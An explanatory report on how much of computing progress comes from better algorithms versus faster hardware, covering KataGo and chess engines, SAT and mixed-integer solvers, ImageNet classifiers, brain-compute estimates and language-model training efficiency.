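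Predicting ownership helps because a win or loss gives the network very little information. If KataGo loses after misjudging one corner, comparing its prediction for each point with the final owner shows where it was wrong, which the result alone can't show. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that learning territory also considerably sped up training in Crazy Zero, a separate program built on limited hardware.

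Multiplying all six factors gives 9.1. The general methods contribute a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones a factor of 2.6. Reaching 50 requires a further factor of about 5.5, which Wu could not explain exactly. He suspected that his short runs understated some of the gains, which were still growing, and that differences in infrastructure accounted for part of the rest.

The general methods may not save the same amount in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) draws on KataGo's search schedule and extra prediction targets, but warns that the best way to divide compute may differ between chess and Go. Go games are long, so completing more games may be more useful in Go than in chess.

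KataGo's developers later used the efficient method to train much stronger networks, which took over 15,000 V100-days compared with the original 513, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is 29 times as much compute, so more than half of the saving over ELF, measured in orders of magnitude, was used to make the program stronger.

These savings are in training compute, not the compute needed to play. KataGo's original network had 20 blocks of two convolutional layers, with 256 channels per layer. These layers had about 24 million weights, which the program applied at each of the board's 361 points. One evaluation takes about 1.7e10 FLOP, so a search of 1,600 positions takes 2.7e13 FLOP. A brain running at Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s would perform that many operations in 0.03 seconds. If a human player thinks for 30 seconds per move, the program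 uses about 1,000 times less compute than the player's brain.

A commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo, running on a single processor core with only one step of search per move, had reached a high amateur rank on a Go server, which older programs couldn't reach even on large clusters. This saving depended on newer hardware, because training such networks would have been impractical on older machines.

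### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers repeatedly overvalue human knowledge. He writes that general methods that use more computation have worked best "by a large margin" over 70 years. Researchers build their knowledge into their systems because it helps within the span of a typical project, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use the extra compute overtake theirs. In his notes on the essay, Nielsen names search and learning as the two main methods of this kind.

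Sutton, who uses chess as an example, recalls that most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when massive, deep search defeated Kasparov. He is broadly right that most of Deep Blue's strength came from search, but the machine also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) list a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for its success, along with its chips and parallel search.

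In his first chess post, hippke took Sutton to mean that extra compute yields gains of orders of magnitude, while clever algorithms yield a factor of two or less. The time-leap tests contradict that reading, since even a factor of 15 is far more than two. But Sutton's main claim is about which methods work best in the long run, and a general method can also be very efficient. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, works for any two-player game with alternating moves and opposed scores, and it needs no expert knowledge of chess.

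The later history of both games mostly supports him. AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games, and Stockfish's developers replaced a formula they had refined for years with a network trained on examples. Yet Stockfish kept its fast search, which contains many techniques that programmers worked out for chess, and the best engines now combine search with learning. KataGo learned from its own games, but its Go-specific methods still reduced the compute it needed by a factor of 2.6. Built-in knowledge therefore still helps when compute is limited, which matters for forecasting how soon a system could run on available hardware.

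Sutton's lesson is a problem for the discount argument because it supports Bostrom's caveat that the efficient versions may come only after the first human-level AI. Chess followed that order. Deep Blue beat the champion with special hardware, and ordinary PC programs could match him only after about another decade of work.

### What depends on the rules of the game

A chess program can predict the exact result of any move because the rules are complete and leave nothing to chance. It can therefore search millions of positions without real-world testing, and it can reject, or prune, a move after finding a single strong reply. A company choosing a product or a scientist choosing an experiment has no exact list of replies and no certain way to score the outcome. Pruning doesn't help much with such choices because a program can't reliably identify the bad options.

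The clear score also speeds up progress, because developers can test a small change by playing thousands of fast games. Grace warns that easily measured skills may improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about. One commenter on Christiano's post also thought chess was unrepresentative, because it has a long, steady history, unlike fields where a single breakthrough changed everything. Christiano replied that machine learning is also a slow accumulation of small tricks, and that facts about several fields are better than none. His reply is reasonable for rates of software progress, but it doesn't make the size of the chess saving a good guess for other tasks.

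Moravec used Deep Blue's speed to put Kasparov's efficiency at 1/30, a figure that shows how misleading that guess could be. Stockfish 8 reached a similar rating at 68 million instructions per second, which by the same reasoning lowers Kasparov's efficiency to about one part in 1.5 million. Kasparov's brain was the same in both comparisons, so the ratio measured how good the chess program was. The rest of his brain's capacity was available for seeing the board, talking and learning things other than chess.

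Equal or better results don't guarantee the same ability, even within the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes opponents that were trained to exploit KataGo and could beat it, despite its superhuman strength in normal play. A Go program can save compute by handling common positions well and still fail in unusual ones, and its rating won't reflect that weakness until someone plays those positions against it.

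## Solvers for logic and optimisation problems

Researchers have run the same old and new solvers on both old and new machines, which none of the chess tests did. Solvers are programs that find exact answers to logic and planning problems. They belong to an older branch of AI, in which programmers write the method themselves instead of training a network.

### Learning from contradictions

Solving a satisfiability (SAT) problem means finding out whether a set of true-or-false variables can meet every condition on a list. Each condition, or clause, can be met in several ways. For example, setting y and z to true satisfies the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z", whatever the value of x. Three variables allow only eight settings, but each extra variable doubles the number, so a solver can't try every setting when there are hundreds of variables.

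In the early 1990s most solvers used a method called DPLL, after the initials of its four inventors. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values this forces, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and changes its latest guess.

Solvers of the late 1990s also learned a new clause from each contradiction. Suppose a problem contains "not p or not a or b" and "not p or not a or not b". The solver sets p to true, guesses 20 unrelated variables, and then sets a to true. One clause forces b to be true and the other forces it to be false. A DPLL solver then sets a to false, but whenever it revises one of the 20 guesses it may set a to true again and hit the same contradiction, up to about a million times (2^20). A clause-learning solver traces the contradiction back to p and a, and adds the clause "not p or not a". It then jumps straight back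 to its guess for p, and never again sets a to true while p is true.

### Exchanging solvers and machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested three old solvers and three new ones on a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III and on a 2019 machine with 2.6 GHz Xeon processors. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. They solved this many:

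| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Any of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

Together, the new solvers on the old machine solved 124 problems, the same number as the old solvers on the new machine. The new solvers averaged 94 problems each, and the old ones 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware.

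The last two rows also show why it is hard to divide the improvement between software and hardware. From a baseline of 87 solved problems, new software or new hardware alone added 37, but the two together added 111. A third of the improvement therefore came only from the combination. The true share may be larger, because the new solvers on the new machine solved almost all the available problems.

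MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition but was the weakest of the new solvers on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues suspect its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Christiano wanted to separate out this kind of adaptation to bigger computers in chess.

The comparison leaves out most of the benefit of clause learning, because all three old solvers already used it. To see what it added, Fichte and colleagues also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in the styles of different periods, without hardware-specific tricks. Knuth's DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the old machine and 4 on the new one, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 and 98. But when a separate program simplified the problems first, DPLL solved 45 on the new machine, more than the 31 that clause learning solved on the old one.

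The result also depends on which problems are tested. Fichte and colleagues chose theirs after trial runs, rejecting some collections because they were too easy for modern solvers and others because they contained problems too large for the old machine. They warn that their findings might not hold for other collections.

A later project compared many more solvers but ran them all on the same machines. Biere (2023) wanted to answer other researchers' claim that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades, so he and his colleagues tested 24 past competition winners from 1992 to 2022. For the 400 competition problems from 2022, the chart in Biere's later talk lists the winners from 2020 to 2022 at the top and the solvers from 1992 and 1997 at the bottom. Recent problems may favour recent solvers, so the project also used problems from as far back as 2002.

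### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of a simple sum, such as total profit, subject to limits on other simple sums, such as total hours of work. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers. Suppose a workshop earns $50 per desk and $40 per bench. A desk takes 6 hours and 1 plank, a bench takes 4 hours and 2 planks, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 planks. If fractions were allowed, the best plan would be 3 desks and 1.5 benches, for $210. Rounding that down to 3 desks and 1 bench would earn $190, but the best whole-number plan is 4 desks and no benches, for $200. Adding a quantity that can be a fraction, such as litres of varnish, would make the problem mixed.

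Solvers usually start by ignoring the whole-number requirement. When the answer contains 1.5 benches, they split the problem into one branch with at most 1 bench and another with at least 2. Plans in the second branch earn at most $180, so the solver can discard that branch after finding the $200 plan. A better method adds a cutting plane, an extra limit that excludes the fractional answer but no whole-number plan. Here, the cutting plane is "at most 4 items in total", and solving without the whole-number requirement then gives 4 desks, with no branching.

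Robert Bixby, who measured the progress of such solvers for many years, found much larger gains than those in the SAT test. Bixby (2012) reports in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that from 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made the commercial solver CPLEX about 3,300 times faster at linear programs, while machines became 1,600 times faster. The combined speedup was 5.3 million times, enough to cut two months of computing to about a second.

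In 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of the solver CPLEX on 1,892 mixed-integer programs, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. He averaged the speed-up from each version to the next and multiplied the averages, which gave a total software speed-up of more than 29,000 times. The largest step, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers added cutting planes and other ideas that had been in the research literature for up to thirty years. Gurobi, a rival solver, became 16 times faster between 2009 and 2012.

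Bixby was chief executive of the company that sells Gurobi, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that he had an incentive to show large gains. His method of averaging matters more. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of versions 1.2 and 11.0, the first and last that Bixby tested, which found an average speed-up of only 68-fold. The time limit probably explains much of the gap between this and Bixby's 29,000-fold figure. Version 1.2 finished only 15% of the problems in time, and if an unfinished problem counts as 30,000 seconds, the measured speed-up can't exceed 300 when a new version takes 100 seconds. This limit is looser for Bixby's figure because he used a chain of comparisons, but nobody measured a 29,000-fold speed-up on any one set of problems.

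Koch and colleagues measured progress over the next two decades more carefully. They ran solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. To measure the hardware gain, they ran unchanged old software on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine.

| Problem type | Software gain | Hardware gain | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
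| Linear programs | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

Measured in orders of magnitude, software contributed 42% of the gain for linear programs and 57% for mixed-integer programs. If the machines in the SAT test also differed by a factor of about 20, the tie at 124 problems means two decades of improvements to SAT solvers had roughly the same effect as a 20-fold increase in compute.

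The 50-fold software gain is partly due to hardware, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores at once and the old mixed-integer solvers used only one. Koch and colleagues couldn't run the new solvers on the old machine, so we don't know how large the gain would have been there.

The average also covers only problems that both generations could solve within a day. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection, even on the modern computer, while the new ones took 104 seconds on average. More time would probably not have helped the old solvers much, since only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours. No one knows the compute-equivalent gain on the 149, and any overall speed-up figure that includes them depends heavily on the time limit. In Koch and colleagues' analysis, raising the limit from one hour to 24 increases the apparent speed-up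 from 37-fold to 335-fold.

More recent benchmarks suggest slower progress. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann 2019, updated March 2026) reports that the solver COPT finished 219 of the same 240 problems within two hours, up from 212 in 2023. Its average time fell from 126 to 101 seconds, though part of that may be due to a different processor. Solvers can now use graphics chips for linear programs, which none of the leading ones did in 2020. On these programs, COPT averaged 25 seconds with an ordinary processor and 15 with a recent graphics chip. Mittelmann also puts the historic speed-up for mixed-integer programs at a trillionfold, but gives no derivation.

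### A survey of 113 algorithm families

Solvers are only a small part of computing, and *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers a wider range of algorithms. According to *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), the study used 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of different methods for the same problem. For large problems, 43% of the families improved at least as fast as hardware did under Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential growth in the number of components on a chip. In 14% of the families, algorithms improved far faster than hardware. About half showed little or no improvement.

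Problem size matters because a better algorithm often changes how fast the work grows. Suppose an old method needs n² steps to process n items and a new one needs n × log₂(n):

| Items | n² steps | n × log₂(n) steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | about 20,000,000 | 50,000 |

Hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take 13 years to match the smaller gain and 31 to match the larger. The gain depends on scale, as do some gains in neural networks. The formulas also leave out constant factors, so a new method whose steps each take 100 times as long as the old method's would save nothing at 1,000 items.

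In their survey, Sherry and Thompson measured the time an algorithm needs in the worst case, which can differ greatly from the time it takes in practice. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published the first method for linear programs whose worst-case time is polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. By the survey's measure, this would be a major advance, but Bixby reports that people quickly stopped using the method for practical computing. Clause learning, by contrast, made SAT solvers much faster in practice, even though they can still take exponential time on the worst problems.

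The half of the families that improved little matters most for the discount argument, because a mind's most demanding task could belong to one of them. Thompson's later keynote, *Algorithm Improvement*, reports that nearly two thirds of the problems already have algorithms with the best possible growth rate, so some families can't improve much further by this measure.

### Factoring and physics

Besides chess and Go, Grace's study covered factoring and physics simulation. The largest number factored grew by 5.5 digits a year, from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. But the computation used for the records had also grown about 10,000-fold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from better methods.

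For simulations of nuclear fusion, software and hardware gains were about equal. For one type of magnetic model, faster computers provided three orders of magnitude of improvement between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms provided another seven. Both results come from a report that argued for funding large simulations, so Grace suspected that the examples had been chosen because they were favourable. Her finding that mixed-integer solvers roughly doubled in speed each year relies on Bixby's tests, so it does not independently confirm his results.

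*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that software often keeps pace with hardware because researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to explore them. If so, software progress would slow down when hardware progress does. The history of solvers partly supports this explanation. Bixby describes how the larger computers of the 1970s let programmers try methods that had been unworkable before. But the ideas behind the 1998 jump had gone unused for decades, although computers had been fast enough for some of them for years.

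### Which problems people measure

Measured gains can be too high because people often choose benchmark problems after a new method has made them solvable. Grace cites João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher who selected problems to illustrate fast progress. One took 311 seconds with a 1994 solver and 0.02 seconds with Grasp from 1996, a 15,000-fold improvement, though the hardware may have differed. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best times on repeated industrial and handcrafted problems fell by only 19% a year. Grace prefers competitions because their organisers choose the problems before seeing the results. Developers can still tune their programs to problems they have seen, which is one reason to keep adding new ones. Biere, Fleury and Froleyks (2023) report that at least 75% of the problems in recent SAT competitions were new.

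Commercial developers also have an incentive to choose test problems that favour their own solvers. In 2018, Gurobi's makers advertised that it was 2.7 times faster than CPLEX, based on 99 of the 240 problems in the standard collection. They later apologised, and Mittelmann removed the three leading solvers from his benchmarks after the other two companies withdrew. He now keeps some linear programs secret to detect whether solvers have been tuned to the public ones. One solver took 4.9 times as long as the fastest on the public problems, but 6.9 times as long when he included the secret ones.

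Problems whose algorithms never improve also attract less attention. Market split problems, a family of mixed-integer programs described in *Operational Research* (2023), were especially hard for the standard method in 1999, when solvers could already handle other problems with thousands of variables. Sherry and Thompson reduced this bias by taking their families from textbooks instead of from reports of success. But textbook authors may also prefer problems with good algorithms, so the true share of families without progress could be higher than half.

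Koch and colleagues point out a less obvious form of selection. People tend to write their planning problems in ways that existing solvers can handle, so versions that no solver can solve rarely enter a benchmark collection.

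## Image recognition and the falling cost of a fixed accuracy

Old and new image classifiers are harder to compare than old and new solvers, which either find the exact answer or don't. A classifier is right only some of the time, and newer ones tend to be both more accurate and larger. Researchers therefore hold accuracy fixed, usually at the level of an old classifier, much as they hold ratings fixed in chess.

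The usual test of image recognition is ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Scores often use top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winners of the yearly ImageNet contest, whose error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. A trained person gets about 5% wrong. The neural network AlexNet won in 2012 with an error of 16.4%, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts its lead over competing models at about 11 percentage points.

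### Training new networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made this kind of measurement common with *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, mostly using existing open-source code. Their AlexNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% after 90 passes through the training photographs. For each of the other networks, they found the number of passes it took to reach the same accuracy and multiplied this by the operations per image and the number of images. These five networks show the trend:

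| Network | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Training gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

An operation here is a multiplication and the addition that follows it, so the FLOP counts are twice the figures given. AlexNet made 90 passes over the training images at 0.77 billion operations per image, or about 69 billion operations for each image in total. EfficientNet-B0 made 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or about 1.6 billion in total. AlexNet needed 44 times as many operations, so the compute required halved about every 16 months.

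Hernandez and Brown compared this with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law, defined in OpenAI's summary as a doubling of operations per dollar every two years. Together, the two gains would cut the cost of a training run 484-fold, from $1,000 in 2012 to about $2 in 2019. The hardware figure comes from an assumed trend rather than measured prices, and OpenAI notes that the trend had recently slowed. Actual bills also depend on cloud prices and how fully a program uses its chips. In the DAWNBench contest, the cost of training to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in the operations needed for that accuracy.

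Most of the 44-fold gain came from fewer passes through the training data. EfficientNet-B0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, while the number of operations per image fell only by half. Fewer passes reduce the compute needed to train a network but not to run it. Hernandez and Brown had less data on run-time compute. They report that a version of ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times fewer operations per image after five years, a halving every 15 months.

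The number of passes also depends on the training schedule. In the standard code, the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, dropped tenfold after 30 passes, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet. This often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. A better schedule can count as algorithmic progress, but an effect this large is a reason not to treat 44 as a precise figure.

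### What changed inside the networks

*MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) gives a worked example of how a network can use fewer operations. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids, called channels, and computes a new stack. Each channel records where some feature appears in the image. In the example, the layer has 512 input and 512 output channels, each 14 by 14, and its filters cover 3-by-3 patches.

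An ordinary convolution computes every output value from a 3 by 3 patch of all 512 input channels at once:

- 14 × 14 positions × 512 outputs × 9 patch values × 512 inputs = 462 million operations

A depthwise-separable convolution splits the work in two. It filters each input channel separately, then mixes the channels at each position:

- filtering: 14 × 14 × 512 × 9 = 0.9 million operations
- mixing: 14 × 14 × 512 × 512 = 51.4 million operations

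The new layer needs 52.3 million operations in total, 8.8 times fewer than the old one. With N output channels and 3 by 3 filters, it needs 1/N + 1/9 of the old layer's operations, so the saving stays below ninefold for any number of channels. Across the whole network, the change cut the operations per image from 4,866 million to 569 million. The network's single best guess was correct for 70.6% of photographs, down only slightly from 71.7%.

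A program with fewer operations isn't always faster. Chips work fastest on dense tables of numbers, so Howard and colleagues designed MobileNet to do 95% of its computation in the mixing step, which is ordinary matrix multiplication.

Hernandez and Brown credit several other changes. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training, and its inventors reported that it cut the training operations needed to match the accuracy of an earlier network, Inception, by a factor of 14. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. ShuffleNet removed many of the connections in the mixing step as well. EfficientNet's developers used a program to search for a good layout, and their network needed 1.8 times less training compute than ShuffleNet. The 44-fold figure doesn't include the compute used for that search.

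Nobody knows how much each change contributed. Wu removed KataGo's components one at a time, but Hernandez and Brown ran few such tests and relied mostly on what each network's developers claimed. They tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, and it didn't learn at all. That suggests the changes depend on one another, in which case their separate gains can't simply be multiplied.

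### Fitting a trend to about a hundred models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, didn't retrain anything. They fitted a formula to the published results of about a hundred ImageNet models:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

D = b + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × log(data)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a and b are constants. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a shortage of either compute or data can keep accuracy low. The year terms represent improvements in algorithms.

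Doubling compute adds 0.154 × 0.693, or 0.107, to C, and each year adds 0.159. Better algorithms are therefore worth a doubling of compute every 0.107/0.159 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamplings of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

That interval becomes extremely wide when compounded over seven years. Halving every nine months gives a 650-fold gain, halving every 25 months gives a tenfold gain, and halving every four months gives a two-million-fold gain. The directly measured 44-fold gain is well within this range.

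The choice of accuracy target can't explain why Erdil and Besiroglu found a faster rate than Hernandez and Brown. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to the target, because AlexNet's accuracy is easy to reach and an easy target makes algorithms look less important. Their formula does give very different rates for different targets, with the compute needed halving every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every three weeks at 88% (both counting only the model's best guess). But they put AlexNet at around 63%, where the formula still implies a halving in under eight months, while Hernandez and Brown measured 16. Hernandez and Brown also found nearly the same rate, a halving every 17 months, at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50. For these two accuracy levels, their direct measurements are better evidence than the formula. At 88% there are no early models to measure, so the formula's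 rate is an extrapolation.

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the credit between algorithms, compute and data. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose that a better algorithm alone raises accuracy by 10 points, more compute alone raises it by 6, and both together raise it by 20. If the algorithm is added first, it gets 10 points and compute gets the other 10. If compute is added first, it gets 6 and the algorithm gets 14. The averages are 12 points for the algorithm and 8 for compute. The method splits the 4 points that require both factors equally between them. The equal split is a convention, because the data can't determine how much of that gain is due to each factor.

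Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, algorithms received 65% of the credit for the improvement in accuracy and compute received 35%. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a much larger recent network, algorithms received 42%, compute 44% and data 15%. Epoch AI, the research group where both men worked, puts the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. These shares of an accuracy gain can't be compared directly with the solver results, which are shares of a speed-up.

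### Later work

Most later measurements concern language models. Even in 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models* could cite only a few earlier attempts to measure algorithmic progress in any area of machine learning. ImageNet had also become less useful as a target, because the best programs made fewer errors than people and the classification contest had ended.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later suggested that, for language models, growing compute rather than the passage of time may account for most of the measured gain. If the same is true of vision, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula mistakes gains that appeared only because networks got bigger for gains that came with time. They mention a small experiment that points the same way. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 digit-reading network and more than halved its errors using modern techniques, with no additional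 compute or data. But when he replaced the network with a miniature version of a newer design, the vision transformer, the new network performed badly at the same compute.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a theoretical estimate that the image classifier ViT-Huge/14 could have been trained with about ten orders of magnitude less compute. The network took 4e21 FLOP to train and classifies 89% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The estimate treats image patches as data points with about 40 underlying dimensions, and nobody has built a network that is close to that efficient. *GATE* sets the maximum gain from algorithms at a much smaller factor of 100,000.

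### Was AlexNet a wasteful starting point?

Critics of the 44-fold figure argue that it measures the removal of waste from one early network, so it is weak evidence about algorithms in general. By the same method, someone could start with an uncompressed image file, shrink it each year with a slightly better program, and report steady progress in software, even though good compression programs had existed all along. The critics also object that the figure counts operations, which don't translate directly into running time.

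When Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet, it had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of 90 passes through the training data. Stopping there would have reduced the measured efficiency gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. They also made a ResNet-50 2.1 times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy just by shrinking it to a suitable size. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more training compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although it was newer.

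The result for ResNet-50 is the most convincing reply to the objection that the gains came only from AlexNet being inefficient. ResNet-50 already had batch normalisation and residual connections, and its designers had three more years of experience than AlexNet's. Yet EfficientNet matched its accuracy four years later with a tenth of the training compute, which is about the same rate of improvement as before. If the objection were right, the gains should have slowed once the starting point was better. ResNet-50 may have been wasteful too, but removing waste is normally a large part of algorithmic progress.

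Hernandez and Brown also argue that the factor of 44 is too low, because it leaves out the progress that produced AlexNet. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and enlarging one to match it might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They suggest that new capabilities might add a factor of 100 or more. This is plausible, but they did not measure it, and nobody built the larger systems that the comparison requires.

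The objection is stronger against extrapolation. Engineers can remove the same waste only once, so a seven-year trend is weak evidence about the next seven years. Researchers also increased compute much faster than they improved algorithms. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell 25-fold. Together these make a 7.5-million-fold gain, and algorithms account for a fifth of it when measured in orders of magnitude.

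### The visual-cortex estimate with different software

Carlsmith's visual-cortex estimate starts from an image classifier, so any waste in the classifier becomes part of the estimate for the brain. His middle case can be written as:

brain estimate = operations per image × 10 images a second × 100 ÷ share of the brain's neurons

The 100 is his allowance for what people do better, and the share, 1% of the visual cortex, is between 0.0001 and 0.001. With EfficientNet-B2 the result was 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Here is the same calculation with two older networks and the newer ones that matched them:

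| Classifier | Accuracy matched | Operations per image | Brain estimate (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | AlexNet | 7.7e8 | 8e14 to 8e15 |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | AlexNet | 4.3e7 | 4e13 to 4e14 |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | ResNet-50 | 3.9e9 | 4e15 to 4e16 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | ResNet-50 | 3.9e8 | 4e14 to 4e15 |

These two pairs are a simple example of the discount argument. The estimate for the brain falls 18-fold in the first pair and tenfold in the second, although nothing about the brain has changed. A 2015 calculation using ResNet-50 would have overestimated the compute needed with 2019 software by at least a factor of ten.

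The comparison works only at a fixed accuracy. ResNet-50 is newer than AlexNet but gives a higher estimate, because it is more accurate and uses five times as many operations per image. In principle, the factor of 100 should be smaller for ResNet-50, but nobody knows by how much.

Better software also changes the estimate much less than Carlsmith's other assumptions do, since his full range for it spans a factor of 30,000. If people needed the whole visual cortex to recognise objects, rather than 1% of it, every figure in the table would be 100 times lower. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than his neuron-based ones, partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing. He takes them as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 isn't much too low.

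### What classifiers leave out

An ImageNet classifier takes one still photograph and returns a label. The visual cortex also helps people judge distance and movement, separate objects from their background, follow them as the eyes move, and guide a hand towards a cup. These additional jobs raise the estimate in Carlsmith's formula, because they leave a smaller share of the visual cortex for recognising objects, and the classifier's compute then has to be scaled up more to cover the rest of the brain.

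Scaling up in this way assumes that the other tasks need as much compute per neuron as recognition does. Some may need less, because they can reuse the same early processing. Howard and colleagues used MobileNet to detect objects, classify faces and work out where a photograph was taken, so a small design can do more than name objects. But none of those tasks involves video or controlling a body.

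A classifier that outscores people on ImageNet may still be worse than they are at recognising objects. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which most people can't tell apart, so the test understates human ability. People also recognise things in fog, in rough sketches and from unusual angles, while classifiers trained on ordinary photographs often fail on such images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that a gain on ImageNet is evidence of better image classification in general only if certain conditions hold. Carlsmith's factor of 100 is meant to cover this gap in ability, but it is a guess, and more compute might not close the gap without different training.

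There is some evidence that classifiers and the visual cortex work in similar ways. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, who describes results since the 1980s in which units in trained networks respond much like neurons deep in the brain. This makes a classifier a more reasonable stand-in for part of the visual cortex than a chess program is for part of Kasparov's brain. But similar responses don't show that the two need similar amounts of computation.

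A trained classifier has also stopped learning, while the visual cortex keeps adapting throughout life. This omission is probably the least serious. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, calculating how to adjust a network in ordinary training takes about twice as many operations as running it. A classifier that learned from every image would therefore need about three times the compute. Several neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted favoured a similarly small factor for learning in the brain, although he considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in his neuron-based estimate.

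## Training language models with less compute

Forecasters usually take their rate of software progress from language models. The most widely used figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, which estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance fell about threefold each year. Over nine years that comes to roughly 22,000-fold, so a training run that once needed 22,000 chips would need only one of the same chips. The 44-fold gain over AlexNet took seven years, which is only 1.7-fold a year.

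Nobody has directly measured a saving of 22,000-fold. Later experiments suggest that most of it exists only for very large training runs.

### Inferring a rate from published models

The measure of performance here is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a training run:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

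N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to results from real models.

They then assumed that better methods work like extra parameters and extra data, and that these "effective" amounts grow by a constant percentage each year. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if better methods were equivalent to doubling parameters every 24 months and data every 12 months, they would be equivalent to doubling compute every 8 months.

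The researchers collected more than 400 models tested on samples of Wikipedia or an older collection called the Penn Treebank, and found enough information to use about 230 of them. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they chose one in which the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the requirement falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

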